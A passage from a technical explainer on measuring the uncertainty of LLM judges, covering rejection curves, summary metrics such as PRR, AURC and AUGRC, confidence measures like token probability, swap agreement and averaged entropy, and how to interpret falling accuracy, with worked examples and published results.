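where each AUC is the area under the corresponding curve. The random curve has an area of 0.70. The oracle passes through 7/10, 7/9 and 7/8 and then stays at 1, which gives an area of 0.935. So the PRR is (0.872 − 0.700)/(0.935 − 0.700), or about 0.73. Confidence in the example delivers 73% of the gain in area that perfect knowledge of the errors would bring. A score with no information has an expected PRR of 0, and one that tends to put errors at the top has a negative PRR.

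The area depends on how it is computed, especially on small sets. Yu and colleagues join the points with straight lines and leave out the conventional endpoint at 100% rejection, which gives 0.787 in the example. Adding the endpoint raises the area to 0.887. These differences shrink as the set grows, but a cap on the rejection rate has an effect at any size. *Why Don't You Know?* ignores rejection rates above 75%, on the grounds that nobody would reject nearly everything. In the example, this cap lowers the PRR from 0.73 to 0.64 because it leaves out a stretch where the curve had already reached the oracle.

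Either value would be high for a real system. *Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 uncertainty methods on five language models. The methods' average PRRs ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 on factual questions with a single right answer, and from 0.26 to 0.43 on questions with several acceptable answers. The perfectly calibrated judge with evenly spread confidence would have a PRR of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.72, so a judge can get a moderate score even when nothing is wrong with its confidence.

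Belaid and colleagues use a rank correlation, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, instead of an area. It runs from −1 to 1, and without tied scores it equals 2 × AUROC − 1, or 0.62 in the example. They computed it for ordinary classifiers, not language models, on 99 datasets. With single decision trees and similar models, the correlation between uncertainty and error was negative on 29% of the datasets, which means the uncertainty score ranked errors worse than chance.

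### How accuracy enters the area

The AUARC depends on a judge's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence identifies its errors. A judge with 90% accuracy and random confidence has an expected AUARC of 0.90, which is higher than the 0.872 of the judge in the example, even though that less accurate judge has far more informative confidence. On a large set, a judge with 70% accuracy whose confidence ranks every correct verdict above every incorrect one has an AUARC of 0.950, so a judge with 96% accuracy and random confidence would outscore it.

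Pacchiardi and colleagues want this mixture because they rank pairs of a model and an error predictor. If they scored the predictor alone, a model that always failed would rank first, since its failures are perfectly predictable. For testing whether a confidence score identifies errors, they point to the AUROC, whose values for random and perfect predictors don't depend on the model's accuracy.

Geifman and colleagues wanted to compare scores across different problems, and proposed subtracting the part of the area that no score could avoid. On a large set, the oracle's AURC is approximately

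AURC_oracle ≈ (1 − A) + A ln A

Their measure, the excess AURC (E-AURC), is the AURC minus the oracle's AURC, so the oracle always has an excess of 0. In the example, the E-AURC is 0.128 − 0.065 = 0.063, using the exact oracle area for ten comparisons.

Subtracting the oracle's area gives perfect confidence an E-AURC of 0 at any accuracy, but the E-AURC of random confidence varies with accuracy. For a judge with accuracy A, random confidence has an AURC of 1 − A and an E-AURC of −A ln A, which is 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.049 at 95%. Random confidence on the more accurate judge therefore gets a better E-AURC than the informative confidence in the example. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, cite earlier demonstrations that the E-AURC still depends on accuracy. The PRR divides by the distance between the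 random and oracle areas, so random and perfect confidence each get the same score at any accuracy.

### The weight of confident errors

Traub and colleagues have a further objection, which applies to the PRR as well: errors near the top of the ranking dominate the area. An error in position k from the bottom stays in the retained set for the first k points of the curve. It lowers accuracy by 1/N at the first of these, by 1/(N − 1) at the next, and so on. Its total weight is

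w_k = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − k + 1)

and the AURC is the sum of the weights of all the errors, divided by N. In the example, the errors in positions 1, 3 and 6 have weights of 0.10, 0.34 and 0.85, so the error at a confidence of 0.85 accounts for two-thirds of the total. On a set of 350 comparisons, an error on the most confident verdict weighs about nine times as much as an error in the middle. In the AUROC it would count only about twice as much.

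Three invented judges show the consequences. Each gives ten verdicts, with position 1 the least confident.

| | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of errors | 1, 10 | 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AUARC | 0.697 | 0.851 | 0.741 |
| PRR | −0.61 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Judges X and Y have the same accuracy and AUROC, but X's area score is far below random and Y's is above it. Judge Z has lower accuracy and AUROC than X, but higher AUARC and PRR. Traub and colleagues argue that a summary measure should never improve when accuracy and ranking both get worse.

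They found the same reversal when they tested two methods on a set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better, but the other had the better AURC. Most of the difference came from a handful of very confident errors among the 446 made by the more accurate method. Among the most confident errors of both methods, they found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. The more accurate method's worse AURC was therefore largely due to faults in the reference labels. This is a serious concern for LLM judges, since many of the labels used to score them are votes that another person would have cast differently.

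Their remedy is to average Chow's error rate, which counts accepted errors as a share of all cases. They call the resulting area the AUGRC and show that it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · A · (1 − A) + ½(1 − A)²

Lower values are better. Judges X and Y both get 0.100, and Judge Z is last with 0.165. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by the AUGRC instead of the AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

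Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train language models on a reward derived from the AURC and consider its heavy weighting of confident errors sensible. A confident verdict is accepted at almost any threshold, so an error there does damage in almost every use of the system. This argument is strong for an evaluator who trusts the labels and will accept only the most confident verdicts. But if the evaluator plans to accept most verdicts, or the labels are noisy, one disputed comparison among the most confident verdicts should not decide which score is better. Reporting the AUROC alongside the AURC makes such cases visible.

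A single number cannot show where on the curve one score beats another. *Robustness and uncertainty* reports areas of 0.9968 and 0.9961 for two scores on a breast cancer dataset, but their curves cross, so the better score depends on the rejection rate. An evaluator who knows how many verdicts a human team can review should read the accuracy at the corresponding rejection rate directly from the curve.

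### Ranking without calibration

A rejection curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, so any rescaling that preserves this order leaves the curve and all its summary measures unchanged. Only the threshold at each point changes. For example, squaring the confidence values turns a threshold of 0.90 into 0.81.

This limits what recalibration can do. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits an S-shaped function that turns scores into more realistic probabilities. As long as the function increases, it can correct an overconfident judge's probabilities without changing how its judgments are ranked. The ranking can change if the evaluator fits separate functions for different kinds of comparison, or rescales the judge's probabilities before averaging them over the two orders of the answers, and grouping scores into bins creates ties.

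Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selective prediction. But it lets an evaluator bound the error rate from the confidence threshold without consulting a curve. If confidence is perfectly calibrated, accepting only verdicts above 0.8 keeps the error rate below 20%. When a judge ranks its verdicts well but is poorly calibrated, the evaluator needs labelled data to find out how accurate the verdicts above 0.8 are. Badshah and colleagues report both calibration error and AUROC for their pairwise judges because these measure separate properties.

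### A rising curve from a multilingual judge

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) provides a real curve of this kind for the commercial judge JEV. The researchers tested JEV on pairs of responses in 47 language varieties. Human raters had scored each response, and the researchers treated the higher-rated one as the right choice and left out pairs with equal ratings. They gave JEV every pair in both orders, averaged its two probabilities, and used the averaged probability of the response JEV preferred as its confidence. Excluding 19 pairs on which JEV was exactly undecided left 5,147.

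| Confidence threshold | Share retained | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.63% |
| 0.70 | 82.11% | 78.66% |
| 0.90 | 53.10% | 83.97% |
| 0.95 | 38.24% | 86.69% |

Accuracy rises at every step because each band of confidence is less accurate than everything above it, so there is no inversion zone at this resolution. By subtraction from the table, JEV was right on about 56% of the pairs below 0.70, 69% of those between 0.70 and 0.90, 77% of those between 0.90 and 0.95, and 87% of the rest. The ranking is useful even though JEV was clearly overconfident. A calibrated judge would have been right on at least 90% of the pairs between 0.90 and 0.95, not 77%.

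The curve stays well below the oracle, which would have reached 100% accuracy after rejecting about 25% of the pairs. JEV's accuracy was still below 87% after rejecting 62% of them, and about a fifth of its errors had a confidence of 0.95 or more. The AUROC of 0.682 also indicates that JEV's confidence is only moderately helpful for finding its errors.

Liu and colleagues found a stronger signal, with an AUROC of 0.839, when JEV checked answers to multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. Accuracy rose from 89.57% overall to 99.18% on the 28% of judgements with a confidence of at least 0.95. The signal was weaker, with an AUROC of 0.599, when JEV rated single responses on a five-level scale. Yet accuracy rose by 33 percentage points at the same threshold, far more than on the pairs. The starting accuracy of 35.91% left more room for improvement, and the threshold kept only 1.72% of the ratings.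 A large rise in accuracy therefore does not prove that confidence ranks the judgements well. The curve for the ratings also climbs from a start below 50%, so the ratings' margins do not meet the conditions of Jones and colleagues' theorem.

Liu and colleagues also sent the roughly 10% of judgements with the lowest confidence to GPT-6.1. On the multiple-choice task, accuracy rose from 89.57% to 92.73%. On the pairs of responses, it stayed at 74.64%, so GPT-6.1 did no better than JEV on JEV's lowest-confidence pairs. Sending those pairs to Qwen3.8-27B instead raised accuracy to only 75.04%.

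## Ways of measuring a judge's uncertainty, compared

JEV returns a probability with every verdict, but a general-purpose language model returns text, so the evaluator has to derive a confidence value from that text, the token probabilities behind it, or further runs of the model. These methods can rank the same verdicts differently and so produce different rejection curves.

### Probability of the verdict token

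At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The evaluator can read the logits for "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict appears and convert them into probabilities:

p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

Confidence is the larger of p(A) and 1 − p(A). For example, logits of 3 for A and 1 for B give a confidence of 0.88 in A. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula, and so do Badshah and colleagues.

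The formula ignores every token except the two it includes. If a model gives 1% to "A", 0.2% to "B" and the rest to other words, the formula returns a confidence of 0.83 in A. A verdict can also have several spellings, each with its own token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies yes-or-no verdicts, therefore adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict before dividing. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and others return none.

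The verdict token's probability is less informative when the judge writes out its reasoning first. On MT-Bench, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning first raised GPT-4o's average confidence from 0.70 to 0.94 and Llama-3-70B's from 0.79 to 0.999. They interpret this as a reduction in uncertainty. But the reasoning has usually settled the choice before the judge gives its verdict, so the token probability may only show that the verdict follows from the reasoning. If the reasoning is wrong, the verdict will be wrong with high confidence.

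Xie and colleagues suspect that judges are also more confident about text from their own model family. When Llama2-70B graded answers from Llama2-7B, its average confidence was 0.95, compared with an average of 0.65 for the six general-purpose judges. However, all the answers in that test came from Llama 2 models, so the result does not show whether Llama2-70B is less confident about other models' answers.

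Xie and colleagues also checked accuracy by confidence band on 220 comparisons about the 2024 Olympics. GPT-4o was right on 33% of verdicts with confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, 63% of those between 0.6 and 0.8, and 68% of those from 0.8 upwards. Accuracy rose with confidence, but average confidence was about 0.97, so at most about 16% of the verdicts can have been below 0.8. A rejection curve would rise as those verdicts were rejected, but the bands do not show whether it would keep rising after that.

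### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The evaluator can also ask the judge how sure it is. Badshah and colleagues instruct the judge to give a confidence score between 0.0 (a total guess) and 1.0 (absolute certainty). This method needs only the judge's text output, so it works with any model.

One weakness of stated confidence is that models reuse a few round numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that the five most common values made up 92% of the answers from Qwen3-32B, which leaves large groups of ties. A model that writes "95" also gave some probability to other digits, and the paper uses these probabilities to turn the stated number into a continuous one. This cut the share of the top five values to 1% and raised AUROC by 0.9 percentage points. Even without this change, the stated numbers had a higher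 AUROC than token probabilities, by about 3.8 points. These results come from ordinary classification tasks, not judging.

The stated number can also have little to do with what the model knows. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from short descriptions. Lail knew the true probabilities and so could measure each prediction's error exactly.

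| Description of the die | Average error (0 to 2) | Average stated confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

A weak description, little more than a statement that the die was weighted, barely changed the error but cut confidence from 91 to nearly zero. With a strong description, the predictions were almost exact, but confidence was only 15. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. Predicting dice is an unusual task for a judge, but it rules out faulty labels as the explanation.

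### Agreement after swapping the answers

An evaluator can run each comparison in both orders and assign high confidence to verdicts that stay the same and low confidence to those that change. This requires two runs but no access to probabilities.

The resulting score has only two values. On a rejection curve, the evaluator can remove all the verdicts that changed, but has no basis for ordering the rest. If a is the share of right verdicts that survive the swap and b the share of wrong ones that do, then

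AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2

An AUROC of 0.68 therefore means that right verdicts survive the swap 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

Swapping the order of the answers can't detect errors that don't depend on position. A judge that prefers the longer answer will choose it in both orders, so its verdict will get the highest possible score even when that answer is worse.

### Entropy of the averaged probability

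Badshah and colleagues combine the swap with token probabilities, in a measure they call bidirectional preference entropy. Let p₁ be the judge's probability for answer A when A comes first, and p₂ its probability for the same answer when A comes second. The average is

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2

and the uncertainty score is the entropy of that average:

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.25 when it comes second. The first run alone would give a verdict of A with a confidence of 0.95, and the second would give B with a confidence of 0.75. Averaging the two probabilities gives A with a confidence of (0.95 + 0.25)/2 = 0.60. The entropy of the averaged probability is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, whereas the entropy of the first run alone is 0.20. This comparison would be among the last rejected under the first run's score,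 but among the first rejected under the averaged score.

The evaluator has to average the probabilities before computing the confidence. Averaging the two confidences, 0.95 and 0.75, would give 0.85 and hide the fact that the runs disagree.

Four invented comparisons show how the averaged score differs from simple swap agreement.

| P(A), A first | P(A), A second | Same verdict in both orders? | Average | Entropy |
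|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | yes | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | no | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | no | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Swap agreement treats the 0.95–0.95 and 0.60–0.60 comparisons as equally certain, while the entropy gives them different scores. But the entropy gives the same score to a judge that is consistently unsure (0.60 in both orders) and one strongly affected by position (0.95 and 0.25). It also rates the 0.99–0.45 comparison as more certain than the 0.60–0.60 one, although the verdict changes with the order. Both measures miss errors that do not depend on position, and the entropy also requires the judge's probabilities.

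Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test verdicts by changing which argument the judge reads before it answers. The judge first writes an argument for each option, as if that option were correct. It then reads each argument in turn and gives its probabilities for the options. Uncertainty is low if one option stays likely whatever the argument, and high if the judge follows whichever argument it has just read. With two options, this takes six runs.

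Wagner and colleagues found that verdicts with low uncertainty were more accurate than those with high uncertainty on five datasets, mostly of ratings and yes-or-no questions. They searched for the best-performing threshold between low and high uncertainty, so the difference may be smaller on new data.

### Agreement among simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues' simulated annotators are several runs of one judge, each prompted with different examples of human preferences meant to make it imitate a different rater. In Badshah and colleagues' five-run version, each run gets five examples from a pool of 50, and confidence is the majority's share of the votes.

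A simpler method repeats the same prompt with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Tian and colleagues do this ten times and use the majority's share of the votes. If the judge writes only a verdict, this share is a rough estimate of the token probability. A judge with a probability of 0.99 for A will choose A in all ten runs about 90% of the time, and one with 0.999 will do so about 99% of the time. Most of these verdicts tie at ten out of ten, so the evaluator pays for ten runs and gets a coarser ranking than the token probability would give. Repetition is more useful when the judge reasons first, because it can reason differently in each run.

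Both methods use a single model, so the same mistaken belief can affect every run. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o was right on about 50% of comparisons under the ten-run method, with a calibration error of 47 percentage points. An error that large suggests that the ten runs were nearly unanimous on most comparisons, whether right or wrong.

### Disagreement among models

An evaluator can give the same comparison to several models and average either their probabilities or their uncertainties. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose uncertainty is one minus a judge's confidence in its preferred answer, and one judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 while another gives it 0.05. Each judge has an uncertainty of 0.05, so their average uncertainty is also 0.05. Their average probability for A is 0.50, which gives an uncertainty of 0.50, the highest possible with two answers. Ba and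 colleagues use the average of the judges' own uncertainties as a baseline, and note that it stays low when confident judges disagree.

Disagreement between models helps identify errors only if the models make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 12 confident errors that JEV made on each of three datasets, along with three LLMs' verdicts on the same items. The task was to rate text against a list of criteria, not to choose between two answers.

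| Dataset | JEV's confidence | LLM verdicts that repeated the error (of 36) | Number expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | 0.89–0.95 | 33 | 17.9 |
| FED-Turn | 0.98–1.00 | 35 | 15.3 |
| FED-Dialogue | 0.97–0.99 | 36 | 27.6 |

The LLMs repeated JEV's answer in 104 of 108 cases, when about 61 were expected. A panel of these models would have been almost unanimous on the errors where a warning was most needed. Some of these errors may be disputable, since the human raters disagreed to some extent on all 24 items from the two FED datasets, but the models' agreement would hide those disputes too.

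Using more models can still make the verdicts more accurate. Tian and colleagues found that a majority vote across models was right on 80.0% of JudgeBench comparisons, compared with 77.4% for the best single model in the same setting. They report calibration but not AUROC, so their results do not show how well the size of the majority separates wrong verdicts from right ones.

### The measures on the same data

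Badshah and colleagues compared these measures as part of their work on the SCOPE method, presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. For the main tests, they drew 2,000 comparisons from each of three sets of human preferences (MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena) and ran four judges: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-70B. They tested simulated annotators and repeated sampling only on the two smallest judges because of the computation required.

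The results for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench were as follows.

| Measure | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one order | 0.752 | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 0.752 | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Swap agreement | 0.766 | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| Entropy of averaged probability | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.777 |
| Simulated annotators | not given | 0.182 | 0.600 |
| Repeated sampling, five runs | 0.837 | 0.212 | 0.464 |

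Averaged entropy had the highest AUROC here and in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset in the main tests, but this example is the most favourable to it. Here it led token probability by 0.073, while the median lead across the 12 combinations was 0.020 and the smallest was 0.001. An AUROC of about 0.7 on 2,000 comparisons, a quarter of them errors, has a standard error of about 0.012. Badshah and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 random splits, but this does not remove the uncertainty because the splits all reused the same comparisons. The smallest leads could therefore be due to chance.

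Token probability had a higher AUROC than averaged entropy in some of the additional tests. With Qwen2.5-7B on a set of safety comparisons, the values were 0.671 for token probability and 0.648 for averaged entropy. On RewardBench with Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically for pairwise judging, they were 0.816 and 0.795. On JudgeBench, no measure reached 0.6 with either of the two judges tested.

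Stated confidence did worst in the main tests. Its AUROC ranged from 0.450 to 0.502, so it ranked errors no better than chance. With Skywork-Critic, its AUROC was exactly 0.500 on all three datasets, and the calibration errors match those of a judge that returns 0.5 every time. It did better in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), where its AUROC ranged from 0.523 to 0.650 in four tests of one judge.

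The results for repeated sampling are harder to interpret. AUROC was around or below chance in five of six tests, although accuracy was well above that of the other methods. Five samples of a verdict token should mostly reproduce the judge's usual verdict, so the rise in accuracy from 0.752 to 0.837 suggests that the runs differed in some other way, such as the prompt. That difference may partly explain the low AUROCs.

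Comparing the AUROCs also requires care because the measures do not all rank the same verdicts. Token probability and stated confidence rank the verdict from a single order, while swap agreement and averaged entropy rank the verdict from two orders, which is usually slightly more accurate. On MT-Bench, the one-order curves for Qwen2.5-14B would start at an accuracy of 0.752 and the two-order curves at 0.766. For Qwen2.5-7B, the second order raises accuracy from 0.757 to 0.807 on RewardBench but lowers it from 0.596 to 0.582 on JudgeBench.

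A two-order curve can therefore be higher because the judge makes fewer errors, because the score identifies them better, or both. The clearest evidence for averaged entropy is its AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.679 for swap agreement, because both scores rank the same verdicts. An evaluator could compare averaged entropy with token probability in the same way, by using each score to rank the same two-order verdicts.

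Results from one task may not hold for another. Liu and colleagues found that JEV's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.740 on MEMERAG, a set of yes-or-no judgements, but only 0.550 on METAL, a set of ratings. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* likewise found that fixed measures do not work reliably across datasets and judges. It instead trains a small confidence estimator for each judge and dataset, which had a higher AUROC than the fixed measures in every setting. However, the evaluator needs labelled comparisons to train the estimator and different ones to draw the curve.

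### Low calibration error with a poor ranking

On MT-Bench, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of any measure, at 0.114, but also the lowest AUROC, at 0.450. Token probability had twice the calibration error but a much higher AUROC. A measure can do well on one and poorly on the other because calibration error depends on the level of the confidence values, while AUROC depends on their order.

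A judge that gives every verdict the same confidence can have a low calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, if a judge is right on 75% of its verdicts and gives a confidence of 0.999 to every right verdict and 0.98 to every wrong one, its average confidence is 0.994. Its calibration error is then 0.244 with the ten equal bands that Badshah and colleagues use, but its AUROC is 1 and its rejection curve matches the oracle.

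The real scores resemble weaker versions of these two cases. If token probability was too high throughout, it averaged about 0.752 + 0.234 = 0.99. The same calculation gives about 0.87 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was therefore closer to the model's accuracy, but it was slightly higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones.

Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1's calibration on JudgeBench, where its calibration error was 26 percentage points for stated confidence and about 34 for token probability. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, with an error of 12 points for stated confidence and 7 for token probability. Neither result shows which measure would produce the better rejection curve.

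Average confidence is no better a guide. Xie and colleagues compared three measures on six judges and found averages of 0.80 for token probability, 0.77 for stated confidence and 0.81 for agreement over five runs. They conclude that the measures follow the same patterns. That may be true of the averages, but Badshah and colleagues' results show that two measures can rank individual verdicts very differently.

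### Ambiguous comparisons and gaps in the judge's knowledge

A judge can be uncertain for two reasons: people may disagree about which answer is better (aleatoric uncertainty), or the judge may not know what people would prefer (epistemic uncertainty). More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but not disagreement among people. A token probability of 0.5 can reflect either kind of uncertainty.

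The two kinds can rank comparisons differently. In an invented example, raters split 55–45 on two poems, and the judge picks the majority's choice. On two legal summaries, 95% of raters prefer the same summary, but the judge knows little about the subject and has a 30% chance of picking the other one. In both cases, the reference label is one rater's vote.

| | Poems | Legal summaries |
|---|---|---|
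| Main source of uncertainty | raters disagree | judge lacks knowledge |
| Chance that the judge's verdict mismatches the label | 45% | 32% |
| Chance that a second rater's verdict mismatches it | 49.5% | 9.5% |

For a rejection curve, the evaluator should remove the poems first because the judge is more likely to disagree with their labels. For human review, the legal summaries should come first because a second rater would do far better than the judge on them, but slightly worse on the poems. So a score that produces a good rejection curve may be a poor guide to which comparisons to send to a person. This conflict largely disappears with correctness labels because the right answer does not depend on who is asked.

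Lail proposes a way to separate the two kinds. The judge predicts how human labels would divide between the options, and a statistical model estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth. Any human labels already collected are then added to it. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the combined estimate m, and it splits into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I

Here p is the true division of opinion. The first part is the expected disagreement among people, and the second, I, is how much one more label would reveal about p.

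Suppose the judge predicts a 60–40 split and its prediction carries as much weight as five labels. The total uncertainty (entropy) is 0.673, of which 0.583 is expected disagreement and 0.090 is lack of knowledge. Ten people then label the item and split 6 to 4. The estimate and the total stay the same, but the part due to lack of knowledge falls to 0.032. A ranking by total entropy would still give the item the same score, even though it now has much less need of further labels.

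On the dice, Lail's two estimates each tracked the right quantity. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the die. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the unpredictability. Total entropy tracked error nearly as well as the epistemic estimate, with a correlation of 0.57.

Lail then used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people labelled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The test was to choose the 10% of pairs for which extra human labels would most improve the estimate of how opinion was divided.

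| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total entropy | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing them by total entropy, which did no better than random choice. Choosing the items with the fewest labels worked almost as well as using epistemic uncertainty, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The statistical model gave nearly the same weight to the judge's prediction on every item, so its ranking mostly followed the number of labels. The experiment supports separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but not the claim that Lail's model can identify which items the judge itself understands poorly. It also measured errors in predicting how opinions would divide, not wrong verdicts, so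 it provides little evidence about the shape of a rejection curve.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues apply the same distinction to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers during training. They measure epistemic uncertainty by how far a comparison lies from the model's training data. On two benchmarks, accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain comparisons to a strong LLM judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number chosen at random. They chose epistemic uncertainty because a stronger judge can supply missing knowledge but can't settle a real difference of opinion.

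Another common approach trains several versions of a reward model and measures how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version with K small scoring modules on top of one language model. If r_k is the score from module k and r̄ the average, the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

u = √[Σ(r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1)]

The modules all receive the same representation of the text from the language model. If that representation leaves out something important, they may all make the same mistake and show little spread.

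### The chance that two ranks are reversed

The measures so far treat each comparison separately. If an evaluator is ranking many answers to the same prompt, other comparisons can help show how reliable a verdict is. For example, a narrow verdict for A over B is more credible if A easily beats C and C beats B.

Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, combine the judge's probabilities from many comparisons into an estimated quality score for each answer. The estimates have means μ, variances and covariances. If answer i currently ranks above answer j, the probability that their true order is the reverse is

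P(s_i < s_j) = Φ((μ_j − μ_i)/σ_ij)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ_ij is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. A lead of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 31% chance of reversal. A lead of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same result. The chance is high when two answers are close in quality or when the evaluator has little evidence about them.

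Fathullah and Gales used this probability to decide which comparison to run next. Their main dataset had 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, which allows 240 ordered comparisons per article. They counted how many comparisons the judge needed to reach 90% of the ranking quality that all 240 would give. When judging coherence, Flan-T5 needed about 83 comparisons with an earlier selection rule and about 28 when the rule was to choose the pair with the highest chance of reversal. Averaging the probabilities over both orders reduced these numbers to about 60 and 20.

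They also tested whether the uncertainty of a whole ranking indicates the ranking's quality. For each article, they computed the entropy of all 16 estimated scores and checked whether it separated the better half of the rankings from the worse half. The average AUROC was 0.546 with one statistical model and 0.649 with another, although the two models produced equally good rankings.

The first test measures how efficiently the evaluator selects comparisons, and the second computes AUROC over rankings, so neither is a rejection curve over single verdicts. An evaluator could use the chance of reversal as an uncertainty score for each pair and draw a rejection curve from it, but these results do not show how well that score would rank the judge's errors.

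## What it means when accuracy falls

A fall in retained accuracy can be a good or bad sign, depending on which verdicts the evaluator removed first. If the evaluator started with the most confident verdicts, a fall means they were more accurate than the remaining ones, as expected with a useful confidence score. A fall after removing the least confident verdicts first means the judge is less accurate on the verdicts it is more confident about.

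### Establishing the direction

| Retained accuracy | Least-confident-first removal | Most-confident-first removal |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | surer verdicts are more accurate (healthy) | surer verdicts are less accurate |
| Stays flat | confidence does not separate right from wrong | confidence does not separate right from wrong |
| Falls | surer verdicts are less accurate | surer verdicts are more accurate (healthy) |

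If an evaluator by mistake passes an uncertainty score to a program that expects confidence, the program removes the most confident verdicts first, and the AUROC becomes one minus its true value. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.863 for JEV on 1,850 pairs of answers. With the sign reversed, it would have been 0.137. A value that far below 0.5 is a reason to check the code before drawing conclusions about the judge.

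Another easy mistake is to sort by the probability of answer A instead of by confidence. A probability of 0.03 for A is a very confident verdict for B, so this order removes the confident B verdicts first, then the uncertain ones, and leaves the confident A verdicts until last. Even with a good judge, the curve then falls before it rises.

The expected direction of the curve also depends on the axes. A healthy curve rises when accuracy is plotted against the rejection rate and falls when it is plotted against coverage. Plotting the error rate instead of accuracy reverses both directions.

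### Why a healthy fall leaves room for confident errors

JEV's results are a clear example of a healthy fall in accuracy. Li and colleagues collected 4,850 of its judgements, of which 3,744 had a confidence of at least 0.9. JEV was right on 94.7% of those and on 67.7% of the other 1,106. Removing the confident group therefore lowers accuracy from about 88.6% to 67.7%.

This fall of 21 points shows that the confident judgements were more accurate than the rest, but it does not show that confident errors were rare. JEV made 198 errors with a confidence of at least 0.9, about 36% of all its errors, although some of these may come from faulty labels. They are a small share of the confident group only because that group is so large.

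A short formula shows what the fall depends on. Let w be the share of verdicts in the confident group, H their accuracy and L the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of H and L, so removing the confident group lowers accuracy by

wH + (1 − w)L − L = w(H − L)

For JEV, the fall is 0.77 × 27 points, or about 21 points. It would be the same if the confident verdicts were 80% accurate, with one in five wrong, and the others were 53% accurate.

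Results from real judges show that the fall in accuracy reveals little about confident errors. The table covers the 350 comparisons in JudgeBench, each with the answers in one order. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Verdicts with confidence ≥ 0.9 | Errors among them | Share of all the judge's errors | Accuracy before and after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
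| JEV | 138 | 9 (6.5%) | 12% | 78.6% → 68.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 299 | 6 (2.0%) | 25% | 93.1% → 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 297 | 30 (10.1%) | 68% | 87.4% → 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28 | 4 (14.3%) | 3% | 64.0% → 62.1% |

Accuracy falls for all four judges, as it should. But two-thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors are in verdicts that an evaluator would accept at a threshold of 0.9. GPT-4.1 mini has the smallest share of its errors among confident verdicts, at 3%, but only because it is seldom confident. Its confident verdicts are wrong one time in seven. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the error rate among confident verdicts and the share of all errors that those verdicts contain.

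### Flat curves

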